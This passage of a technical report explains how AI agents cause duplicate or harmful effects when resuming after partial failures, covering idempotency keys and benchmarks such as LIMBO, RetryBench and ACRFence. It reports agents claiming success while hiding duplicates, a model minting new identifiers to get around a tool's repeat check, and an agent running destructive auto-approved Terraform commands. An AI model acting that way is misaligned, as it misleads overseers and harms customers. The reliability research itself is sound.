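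A tag with the date and time of the run would have made the duplicates easy to recognise wherever AWS supports tags. For other resources, the agent could have looked for a creation time after 10 p.m. that day. Terraform normally shows what it will destroy and waits for approval, but Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve". He has since moved the state file to shared storage, added deletion protection and separate backups, and now runs Terraform commands himself.

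### When a fresh read is wrong or impossible

Many services answer searches from an index that lags behind the data. Stripe lets a company search its subscriptions by a mark it has added. New data normally appear in search results in under a minute but can take up to an hour during an outage, so Stripe advises against using search to check a recent write. According to *Read consistency* by Chargebee, another billing service, retrieving a single subscription returns its current state, while a filtered list may return an earlier one. At Kit, an e-mail marketing service, counts and filtered lists can lag by up to five minutes.

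After a halt, the company should therefore retrieve the subscriptions in slice 38 one by one. At the price tool's speed of about 83 a second, this takes two minutes. Retrieving all 1,000,000 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so lists make more sense for the other slices once the delay has passed.

Li measured the effect of such delays in six simulated services. Agents received an error for writes that had in fact taken effect, then read the system before trying again. The agents duplicated 13.4% of these writes when reads lagged and 0.8% when reads were current.

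Some services don't let an agent read back what it wrote. One of Li's simulated social networks had no list of posts. When a write there took effect despite an error, the stronger models asked a human operator for help in 87% of episodes. They duplicated 13% of these writes, compared with about 30% where they could read their writes back. Agents that could read often trusted a result that did not yet include the earlier write. If the price rise also has to reach a payment provider that the company can't query, the company should list the affected subscriptions as unknown and ask the provider for its records.

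Even an accurate read becomes outdated as other people make changes. A database can return all 1,000,000 subscriptions as they stood at one moment, but a customer may change plan a second later. Any program that acts on the result should therefore recheck each item when writing to it, as the conditional backfill did.

That check can also use old data if it depends on another table. Suppose an agent wants to delete an $11.00 plan only if no subscription uses it, but a customer is just joining the plan, so the deletion has to wait for a lock. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that in PostgreSQL the check can use a snapshot from before the other change became final, so it would miss the new customer. The agent can avoid this by locking the plan first and then looking for subscriptions in a separate command, as long as every program that adds a customer takes the same lock.

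## What makes it safe to repeat a step?

Even after a careful count, the company may have to resend some price changes without knowing whether the first attempt failed. Repeating a write is safe if the second copy has no further effect. Engineers can ensure this with fixed values, conditional writes, unique constraints or idempotency keys.

### What idempotent means

We can treat a step as a function f that takes a system's state x and returns the state afterwards. The step is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x.

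"Set the price to $11.00" is the function f(x) = 11.00, so applying it twice still gives f(f(x)) = 11.00. "Raise the price by 10%" is g(x) = 1.1x, so applying it twice gives g(g(x)) = 1.21x, and applying it five times would turn $10.00 into $16.11.

The state used to judge whether a step is idempotent has to include every effect that matters. "Set the price to $11.00 and e-mail the customer" is not idempotent, because repeating it sends another e-mail. An extra line in a log usually doesn't matter.

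The formula also assumes that nothing happens between the two copies of the command. Suppose the price goes up to $11.00, a support worker restores it to $10.00 after a complaint, and then a delayed second copy of "set the price to $11.00" arrives. Although the command is idempotent, the second copy undoes the support worker's change and raises the price to $11.00 again.

### Four ways to make a repeat harmless

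The simplest way to make a step safe to repeat is to write a fixed value, such as "set the price to $11.00". The price tool has to calculate each new price once, before the operation starts, and save it. Otherwise, if the agent restarts after raising a price from $10.00 to $11.00, it could add 10% to the current price and send "set the price to $12.10". That command is also idempotent, but it applies the increase a second time.

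The company can also use a conditional write, as in the backfill. The condition "only if the price is $10.00" stops an ordinary repeat, but not one that arrives after the support worker has restored $10.00. A version number that goes up by one at every change to the record avoids this:

```sql
UPDATE subscriptions
SET price = 11.00, price_run = 7, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 42 AND version = 4;
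```

Once this command has run, the version is 5 and never returns to 4, so no later copy can match. But an unrelated change, such as a new address, can make even the first copy fail. The sender then has to read the record, and if it has the mark for run 7, the price change went through.

A unique constraint is a database rule that no two rows may have the same values in certain columns. The company could keep a table of price changes in which each pair of operation and subscription may appear only once, and add a row in the same transaction that changes the price:

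```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO price_changes (operation, subscription_id)
VALUES ('price-rise-2026', 42);
UPDATE subscriptions SET price = price * 1.1 WHERE id = 42;
COMMIT;
```

A second copy fails at the insert, and the database undoes the whole transaction, so even a step like "raise the price by 10%" is safe to repeat.

An idempotency key, sent with each request, gives similar protection to a caller that can't run its own commands in the database.

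The methods differ most when something else happens before the repeat arrives. In this table, the wrong prices are in bold:

| Protection | Repeat arrives at once | Repeat arrives after support restored $10.00 | Repeat arrives after a move to a $15.00 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("raise by 10%") | **$12.10** | **$11.00** | **$16.50** |
| Fixed value | $11.00 | **$11.00** | **$11.00** |
| Condition on the old price | $11.00 | **$11.00** | $15.00 |
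| Condition on the version | $11.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Unique constraint | $11.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Idempotency key that has not expired | $11.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |

### What the service does with a key

AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes the usual procedure. When a request arrives, the service looks up its key. If the key is new, the service carries out the request, stores the response with the key and returns it. If the key is already there, the service returns the stored response and changes nothing.

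The service has to record the key and make the change in one transaction. Otherwise, as AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby explains in an article reproduced by the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), it could do one without the other. In the price example, a crash after storing only the key would leave subscription 42 at $10.00 for good, because the service would treat the retry as a request it had already completed. A crash after changing only the price would let the retry raise it again.

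*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related fault in the MPP protocol. If a response is lost and there is no stable record of the request's key, a retry can charge twice for the same request. The proposed repair stores the key, the cost and the result together.

Services differ in what they return for a repeated request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of Stripe's interface saves the first response and returns it to every repeat, even if it was a 500 error (a server failure). An agent that keeps retrying with the same key could therefore keep receiving the same error. It should read the record before trying a new key, because the change may have gone through and a new key could repeat it. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response.

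If a request reuses a key with different arguments, the service should refuse it. Amazon's server rental service EC2 returns an IdempotentParameterMismatch error in this case, according to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, and Stripe makes a similar check. This check would catch the restarted agent that recalculates prices, because its request for subscription 42 would have the old key but a new price of $12.10.

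If a repeated start request arrives after the customer has deleted the server, EC2 reports that the server is terminated and doesn't start another. Featonby considers this the least surprising response. However, each EC2 key is valid only within one region or, for some requests, one zone within a region. An agent that switched to another region after a failure and reused the key would get a second server.

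### When keys expire

Services keep idempotency keys for very different periods. Chargebee recognises a repeat for 30 minutes. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours in version 1 of its API, and its *API v2 overview* gives 30 days for version 2. Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely. Featonby calls indefinite storage impractical for Amazon's services and adds that a new request might eventually use an old key by chance.

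After a key expires, the service treats a repeat as a new request. Suppose the billing service keeps keys for 30 minutes and the agent restarts the price rise from slice 1 as soon as it halts. The first pass took about 75 minutes to reach the halt, so if the second runs at the same speed, each repeat arrives about 75 minutes after the original, when its key has expired. If the command is "raise by 10%", all 374,200 customers get a second increase and pay $12.10, even though the agent reused every key correctly.

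A 24-hour period would make that restart safe, but not one on Monday after a halt on Friday. The mark for run 7 on each subscription doesn't expire, so the price tool should both check the mark and send the key.

### A key for the price rise

A good key names the operation, the item and the step. For subscription 42 it could be:

`price-rise-2026:subscription-42:set-price`

Without the operation in the key, next year's price rise would look like a repeat of this one. Without the item, the service would accept the change to the first subscription and reject or ignore the rest. The step distinguishes the price change from the e-mail about it, whose key would end in `send-email`.

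The key shouldn't contain a slice number, because a restarted agent may divide the subscriptions differently. It shouldn't contain the run number either. If the company fences off run 7 and starts run 8 to finish the job, run 8 has to send the same keys as run 7 and put its own run number in a separate field for the fence.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds its keys differently, by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, the contents of the request and a rounded time. This works if the harness computes the key once and stores it with the request. If another agent recomputes it the next morning, the key will be different because the identifier and the time have changed. Because the key also depends on the contents, a request for $12.10 would get a new key, and the service would accept it instead of reporting a mismatch.

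A hash of the contents alone is no better, because two identical requests may both be intended. Featonby points out that a customer may want two identical servers. A subscriber may likewise be owed two separate refunds of $1.00.

Stripe suggests random keys, which avoid accidental matches, but the harness has to save each one before sending the request. If the harness builds the key from the operation, item and step instead, it can rebuild the key even after losing its history. The example key has 41 characters, which is within EC2's limit of 64 and Stripe's of 255.

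The harness should attach the key itself, because a model may invent a new key when it retries or pick the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models the valid key for a request that had timed out, and sometimes an invalid key as well. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered with the valid key in all 40 trials without the invalid key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key". The other two models used the valid key every time.

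### The LIMBO benchmark

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to find out whether the model, the harness or the tool should ensure that each intended effect happens exactly once. Its six simulated services post to social networks, charge customers, manage support tickets, send e-mail, store data and deploy software. Twelve task templates combine these services. In one, the agent announces a software release on two social networks, opens a ticket and e-mails a summary.

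In most episodes, LIMBO causes a fault in one chosen write. There are twelve kinds of fault:

| What the agent sees | What really happened |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The service never carried out the write |
| Timeout | It carried out the write, but the reply was lost |
| Timeout | It carried out the write 90 seconds after the request |
| Timeout | It carried out the write between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the request |
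| Error 500 | It never carried out the write |
| Error 500 | It carried out the write |
| Timeout on a batch | It carried out the first half |
| Success | It received the request twice and carried out both copies |
| Temporary refusal, rate limit, long outage or renamed field (four faults) | It never carried out the write |

A program then compares a ledger of every effect with what the task required. It counts a duplicate even if the agent later undoes it, because a double charge still happened even if it was refunded. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models, using one minimal harness and three production harnesses.

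### Why checking first is not enough

An agent should check whether a write took effect before sending it again, but Li proves that this check can't guarantee exactly-once behaviour if the original request may still be in flight.

Suppose an agent sends the command "raise subscription 42 by 10%" without a key, and the request times out. The request may have been lost, or it may still take effect later. Suppose also that a recovery procedure uses only what it can observe, and always raises the price within an hour if the request was lost.

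1. If the request has disappeared, only another request can raise the price. The procedure therefore sends one within the hour.
2. Now suppose that the original request is delayed and takes effect after two hours. Until then, every read shows $10.00, just as it would if the request had disappeared.
3. The procedure has the same information in both cases, so it again sends another request within the hour.
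4. The original request takes effect later, and the price rises to $12.10.

The same argument works for any time limit, as long as the delay is longer than the limit plus any lag before new data appear in reads. A better model doesn't help, because the information it would need doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (2026) makes this point about a card payment submitted 90 seconds ago, which may not yet have an outcome for a query to find.

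The proof covers procedures that always finish the task. An agent can avoid the duplicate by leaving the price alone and reporting it as uncertain. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can instead wait that long and then check. Fencing off the run also works, because the service then refuses the delayed request.

### Why reusing one key is enough

Li's other proposition is that an agent can keep sending a request with the same key until it receives an answer, provided that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

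1. The original request, every retry and any copy made by the network have the same key. At most one of them can therefore take effect.
2. The agent keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request. At least one copy therefore takes effect.
3. The write takes effect at least once and at most once, so it takes effect exactly once.

The agent doesn't need to know what happened to the original. Liu and colleagues compare possible responses when a read hasn't found the effect. Applied to "raise the price by 10%", their comparison gives these prices:

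| Response to the timeout | The request disappeared | It is still in flight | It took effect, but the read is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | $11.00 | $11.00 | $11.00 |
| Send again with a new key | $11.00 | **$12.10** | **$12.10** |
| Do not send again | **$10.00** | $11.00 | $11.00 |

A retry with a new key gives the right price if the original request was lost, but Liu and colleagues still count it as unjustified, because the agent couldn't have known that. They also note that adding a key to the retry doesn't help if the original request had none.

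The proof holds only if the key has not expired and the service eventually returns a real outcome, which Stripe's saved 500 errors may prevent. Many simultaneous retries can also overload a recovering service. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* therefore recommends waiting longer before each retry and adding a random amount to each wait, so that callers don't all retry at once.

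### What the agents did

The six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of writes when the reply to a timed-out request was lost. They usually checked first, found that the write had taken effect and moved on. But they duplicated 56% of writes when the original request was still pending, and 74% when the service received the request twice.

| Model | Lost reply, false error or half-finished batch | Request still in flight | Request received twice |
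|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The last column is almost the same for most models because the agent receives only a success message when a request arrives twice. The result depends on whether the write was idempotent or already had a key.

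Some agents waited before checking an in-flight request, but not long enough. All 123 that waited at least a minute before sending again caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services where changes take time to show up in reads. They had waited for the documented delay, but counted it from the error instead of from when the request took effect. For example, a service might send an e-mail 90 seconds after the request and show it in the Sent folder two minutes later. An agent that checked two minutes after the error would find nothing and send a second e-mail.

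Li repeated part of the experiment with four models and added keys to every write that was not already idempotent. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without any other change.

| What happened to the write | Original tools | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply after a timeout | 9% | 4% |
| False 500 error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
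| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Request received twice | 74% | 7% |

Among late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 56 retries whose original request had no key, 68% of which caused one, and from 2 retries in which the agent changed the key. When ordinary software attached keys automatically, agents completed 99% of tasks exactly once.

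The choice of harness made little difference to duplicate rates, which ranged from 26% to 30% across the four harnesses with the original tools. But when client software silently repeated timed-out requests without keys, a common convenience feature, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate had already happened by the time the model saw a result.

A safety layer could also make a strong model less careful. Li tested software described as checking before any identical retry. In episodes with late requests, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help 3% of the time with the software, compared with 12% without it, and the model's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The software's check couldn't detect in-flight requests either.

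In 80% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported success and listed nothing as uncertain. An automatic check of the result may also miss a duplicate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a payment task in which a second payment costs the user $200 but still passes the task's own test, which checks only who received money and whether each payment was $200.

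LIMBO can't show how often duplicates occur in practice, because its percentages apply only after a fault. Li simulated the services and wrote just twelve task templates, the longest with about ten writes. The uncertainty ranges are therefore wide. GPT-6 Astra's rate for in-flight requests, for example, has a range of 13% to 42%. The size of the improvement also depends on Li's tools, since only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write originally accepted a key. The experiments with more keys and with waiting are exploratory, because Li added them after registering the original plan.

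On the other hand, every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which probably made the agents more careful than usual. When Li removed that instruction for six models, the duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 58% to 71%. The proofs also support using keys, and they hold for any model.

### Half-finished batches

LIMBO's batch fault is a small version of slice 38. The agent inserts four database rows with one request, the service stores the first two, and the request times out. Sending the whole batch again would store those two rows twice, so the agent should read the table and insert only the missing rows. With the original tools, the four models caused duplicates in 25% of these episodes. They caused none with keys, because LIMBO's service resumed each batch where it had stopped.

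A real service may not do this. Suppose the price tool sends slice 38 as one request with one key, and the service makes each price change separately. If the service stores the key only at the end, a retry repeats the 4,200 finished changes. If it stores the key at the beginning and treats every later copy as a repeat, the retry skips the 5,797 subscriptions that the first attempt never reached. One key per subscription avoids both errors, even if the tool sends the changes in groups.

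### Waiting instead of using keys

If a service guarantees that no request can take effect after a certain time, software can hold back the retry until then and check first. Li tested this with late requests, using a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a variable delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours:

| Method | Exactly once, fixed delay | Exactly once, variable delay | Average task time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
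| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Software attaches keys | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |
| Know the real delay in advance | 100% | 99% | 19.5 minutes |

Waiting did slightly better than keys when the delay was short and fixed. When the delay varied, an hour's wait was long enough in only 82% of cases. The figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails if some requests take longer.

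Waiting may suit a halted bulk operation better than it suited these tasks. The company can wait once for all 3 unanswered writes, and an extra hour matters little if the mixed state is harmless. It still needs the billing service to specify how long a request can remain active, because an hour without news doesn't show that the requests can no longer take effect.

### When a service accepts no key

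Many tools that agents use don't accept idempotency keys. MCP lets a tool declare itself idempotent, but Li notes that this is only a hint. It gives the agent no key to send. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined how 98,291 MCP tools use the standard hints and found that the hints can't fully express any of the guarantees needed to prevent duplicated or missing effects.

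A protocol that supports keys may not require them everywhere. In the payment protocol ACP, the ordinary web interface requires a key to complete a checkout, but *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* found that the MCP version leaves it optional. A shop could therefore receive a valid order from an agent and be unable to tell whether it is a retry. In a draft internet standard, Jena proposes a common header for keys on the web.

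Without a key or another safeguard, the company has to risk either repeating the effect by sending again or omitting it by assuming the first attempt succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov add that undoing a write whose outcome is unknown can also be wrong, since it may refund a payment that nobody made. AWS recommends repeating a step after an interruption only if it is idempotent, and attempting a card charge or text message at most once if the receiver can't recognise repeats.

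The company can avoid that choice for the 3 unanswered price changes if the billing service supports fencing. It can fence off run 7, read the 3 subscriptions directly, and then send the change only to those without the mark.

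## Why do agents add damage when they continue after a partial failure?

Idempotency keys and unique constraints prevent duplicates only if a repeated request has the same identifier as the original. An ordinary program can easily ensure this. If the price tool crashes and restarts, the same code reads the same saved list and sends the same request for subscription 42, with the same key. A model writes each request anew, so after a halt it may choose a different key, amount or plan, and the billing service may accept the result as a new request.

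Suppose subscription 42 already costs $11.00, but the resumed agent doesn't know this:

| What the agent changes | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Raise by 10%", original key | $11.00, because the service recognises the repeat |
| The key | "Raise by 10%", new key | **$12.10** |
| The amount | "Set to $12.10", original key | $11.00, because the service refuses the mismatch |
| The plan | "Move to the new $11.00 plan", new key | $11.00, but **the customer loses the old plan's terms** |

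A search for duplicates would miss the change of plan, because it isn't a duplicate. In their study of tool interfaces, Trofimov and Novikov also note that an operation may have a different effect when repeated.

### Why temperature zero does not help

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same reply, but in practice the replies often differ.

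Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in groups, and group size affects the order of additions, so the scores for one user's request depend slightly on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that a last-digit difference can change the reply when the two best tokens have similar scores.

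Thinking Machines gave a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that fixes the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, that software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

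The noise matters most when several tokens are plausible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured negligible variation for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. This may be why a resumed agent tends to write the same amount again but a different key. The instructions almost completely determine "$11.00", but many characters are equally plausible at each position in a random key.

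One different word in an agent's output can change all its later steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software tasks. Two runs of one task at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

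A resumed agent can act differently from before, even on a perfectly repeatable server, because its input has changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) treats a model's output as a function of its weights, full context, method of choosing tokens, random numbers and numerical environment. Two runs are certain to match only if all of these match. After the halt in slice 38, the agent's history contains an error message or a summary, and the billing service returns a mixture of old and new prices. Fixing the random numbers with a seed doesn't undo either change.

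### Duplicate payments after restoring a checkpoint

Many harnesses can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a crash, but this restores only the agent's history, not the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with Claude Code, the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent created a random reference for each transfer, which the bank used to detect duplicates. In all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint from just before the transfer, the bank carried out the transfer twice. This never happened in 10 trials without a checkpoint.

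The comparison shows that restoring the checkpoint caused the duplicates, but an ordinary program would also have paid twice if it drew a new random reference after the restart. Saving the reference before the checkpoint would fix that program, and it might have helped the agent too by giving it a reference to copy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents "inevitably" make different tool calls after a restore, but 10 trials with one model can't support a claim that strong.

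They also collected reports of repeated or leftover effects from the users and developers of 12 agent frameworks and tools, and found none that guarantees an agent's tool call will take effect exactly once. LangGraph can run a paused step again when it resumes, which makes the tools in that step act twice. One of its maintainers confirmed the problem and called it hard to fix. Users of CrewAI reported repeated e-mails, and users of the automation program n8n reported repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit that rewinding an agent can't undo outside effects. These reports show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. Some also describe ordinary software bugs, such as a program that starts the same agent twice.

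Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that would keep a log of irreversible effects. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring differences in references and times but not in amounts or recipients. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier reply and the tool would not run again. If the purpose differed, ACRFence would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues did not evaluate this remedy, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

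### Harm in recorded AppWorld runs

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose naturally from errors in code that agents had written on AppWorld, whereas most studies of recovery inject faults on purpose. They replayed 200 episodes and confirmed a partial execution in 145, meaning that the failed block of code had changed the database.

They compared the database at three points: before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. A recovery counted as harmful if the agent made a change that the task didn't allow. Putting the wrong product in a shopping cart was not harmful by this definition, but buying it was. The outcome was clear in 143 of the 145 confirmed episodes, and the recovery was harmful in 30:

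| Model | Clear cases | Harmful | Duplicates | Deletions | Wrong new writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Four other models | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **143** | **30** | **20** | **4** | **6** |

In the sample, 30 of 143 confirmed partial executions (21%) led to a harmful recovery, but newer models are over-represented. Trofimov and Novikov drew 100 episodes from models released before 2025 and 100 from later ones, although the older models account for 1,403 of the 1,917 episodes in the full collection. After correcting for this, they estimate the rate at 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

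A third of the harmful recoveries involved deletions or wrong first-time writes. In three, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. In others, it ordered a product nobody had asked for or stored the text of a message as a street address. Agents almost never repaired such damage, and in all 30 cases it remained at the end of the run.

A monitor that looks for repeated calls would miss much of this damage. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when an agent's first block after the failure repeats a type of write that had already succeeded. The rule detected 75% of the harmful duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, including those in episodes without a confirmed partial execution. It can't detect a first-time deletion.

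These numbers are weak evidence about current agents. Only 9 of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026, and more than half of the clear cases came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a single configuration. The other models from 2025 and 2026 produced five clear cases, one of them harmful. Nearly all confirmed episodes involved one simulated shopping app. Models also did most of the labelling, although a human author checked 60 episodes on which the models had agreed and disagreed with their label in only one.

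The study also lacks a comparison with similar blocks that did not fail. An agent that orders the wrong product after an error might have ordered it anyway, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the partial failure caused all the harm. The duplicates are more clearly connected to the failure, because the agent was rewriting code that had already taken effect.

### Keys that the model chooses

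An idempotency key should prevent the duplicates, but somebody has to choose it. Trofimov and Novikov let the model choose it in a small pilot with 17 of the episodes. They replayed each episode up to the failed block and let gpt-oss-20b continue at temperature zero. The model could write through a tool that required an identifier for each operation and recognised repeats.

Of the 17 continuations, 6 were harmful without the tool and 5 with it. The model often bypassed the tool, so Trofimov and Novikov also tried rejecting every write that did not go through it. That stopped the bypassing, but 7 continuations were harmful. The differences are too small to mean anything, and there was no sign of a benefit.

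The tool worked as designed, but the model gave new identifiers to old operations. In ten episodes, the researchers themselves assigned the correct identifiers to the calls in the failed block. The tool then reported three conflicts when the model repeated completed work, and each time the model chose a new identifier to get around the conflict. Within the task, this looks like fixing an error. Trofimov and Novikov also cite Rubicon, an experiment with injected crashes in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

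Stronger models do better when the right key is in front of them. In RetryBench, two of the three models always reused it, but a second, invalid key sometimes misled GPT-5.6 Luna. Liu and colleagues found that Luna's choice depended on how the prompt described the invalid key, with 40 trials for each wording:

| Description of the invalid key | Reused the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left the request unresolved |
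|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Every prompt stated that different keys don't protect against each other. Three more phrasings of each kind gave a similar gap. With names like "possible recovery key", 27 of 120 retries were correct, compared with 113 of 120 with neutral names. An explicit warning that the invalid key was not a recommendation also made Luna less likely to use the valid one.

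In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues offered no key and changed only the order of the options in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks. If a harness update reorders the options, the same model could therefore make different recovery decisions.

RetryBench has only four synthetic software tasks with one decision each, and the models answered without first reasoning at length. A company also wouldn't normally show an agent an invalid key labelled as a recovery key, though an old log might contain a key from another request.

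### Keys computed from the request

The harness could compute the key from the contents of each call instead of depending on the model. Trofimov and Novikov checked which writes in the recorded runs would have matched an earlier successful call, but they did not run agents with such keys.

The 30 harmful recoveries contained 132 harmful writes. Of these, 100 would have matched an earlier call under a rule that required identical contents apart from login details. Looser rules that ignored some fields would have matched 104 to 118. Depending on the rule, every harmful write would have matched in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries. None of the six recoveries with wrong new writes would have been fully covered, because a first order for the wrong product has no earlier call to match. A key based on a write's contents can also miss copies with small changes. In one task, gpt-oss-20b stored copies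 of the same address under new names, and only the loosest rule recognised them.

The same keys would have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required. Those writes occurred in 30 episodes, 23 of which contained no harm. For example, an agent adds a product to a cart, clears the cart, and then needs the product again for another order. The second addition has the same contents as the first, so the service would ignore it and the order would be incomplete.

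The price rise could have this problem after a rollback. Suppose the company discovers an error in its announcement, sets the 374,200 changed prices back to $10.00, and raises them again a month later. The request "Set subscription 42 to $11.00" has the same contents both times, so it gets the same key. If the service still has the old keys, it treats all 374,200 new requests as repeats and leaves the prices at $10.00.

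### When the model judges each item

So far the agent has applied one rule to every subscription. It might also have to judge each one, for example by reading support messages and exempting customers who seem to be in financial difficulty. A borderline customer could get a different decision after the operation resumes. This is an inference from studies of how models judge items in batches and how judgments change between model versions, applied here to a halted operation.

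In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models judge 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25 per prompt, then put the same items into different random batches and compared the decisions. On two ambiguous tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11% to 22% of decisions changed with five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 6% to 15% changed with four models of 14 to 32 billion. Some of this is ordinary noise, since rewording the instruction also changed some decisions, but the new batches changed 4 to 13 percentage points more than any such minor edit.

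A model judging the twelfth of 25 customers in a prompt has already read the other 24 customers' messages and written 11 decisions, and both affect its judgment. Xie and Alanwar found that replacing a model's earlier decisions with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of its decisions, while replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%.

Accuracy measures can miss this. Agreement with human labels was almost the same whether the models judged items alone or in batches, because errors in one direction roughly cancelled those in the other. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) found that accuracy stayed stable for most of eight models with up to 100 tweets in a prompt. Stable accuracy is good enough for estimating how many customers are in difficulty, but each customer is affected by the decision on their own case.

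Suppose a borderline customer gets an exemption in a share p of all possible batches. The customer then gets different decisions in two random batches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% if p is 0.5 and 9.5% if p is 0.95. If the resumed agent judged the 4,200 finished customers of slice 38 again, a change rate of 11% to 22% would reverse 462 to 924 decisions. The damage would be smaller for a clearer question. When the models judged whether product reviews were favourable, only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed, which would mean about 120 to 160 customers here.

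Even without a halt, the agent judges customers in different batches, so it treats borderline customers inconsistently. After a halt, it may also judge the same customer twice and reach opposite decisions, and a new model version may apply a stricter or more lenient standard to everyone after slice 38.

Scoring standards seem to change often between model versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions that scored the same essays, and severity shifted in all five. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that, for three families of open models, changing the version altered which items ranked in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same version did. The direction was unpredictable, and one more capable model was more lenient than its predecessor. A better average doesn't prevent this, because a new version can be more accurate overall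 and still fail on items that the old one got right (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026).

For instance, if the old version exempted 5% of customers and the new one exempted 8%, about 18,800 more of the remaining 625,797 customers would avoid the price rise, while similar customers in slices 1 to 37 would pay it. The company might not know that the version had changed, since a provider can release a new model under the same name.

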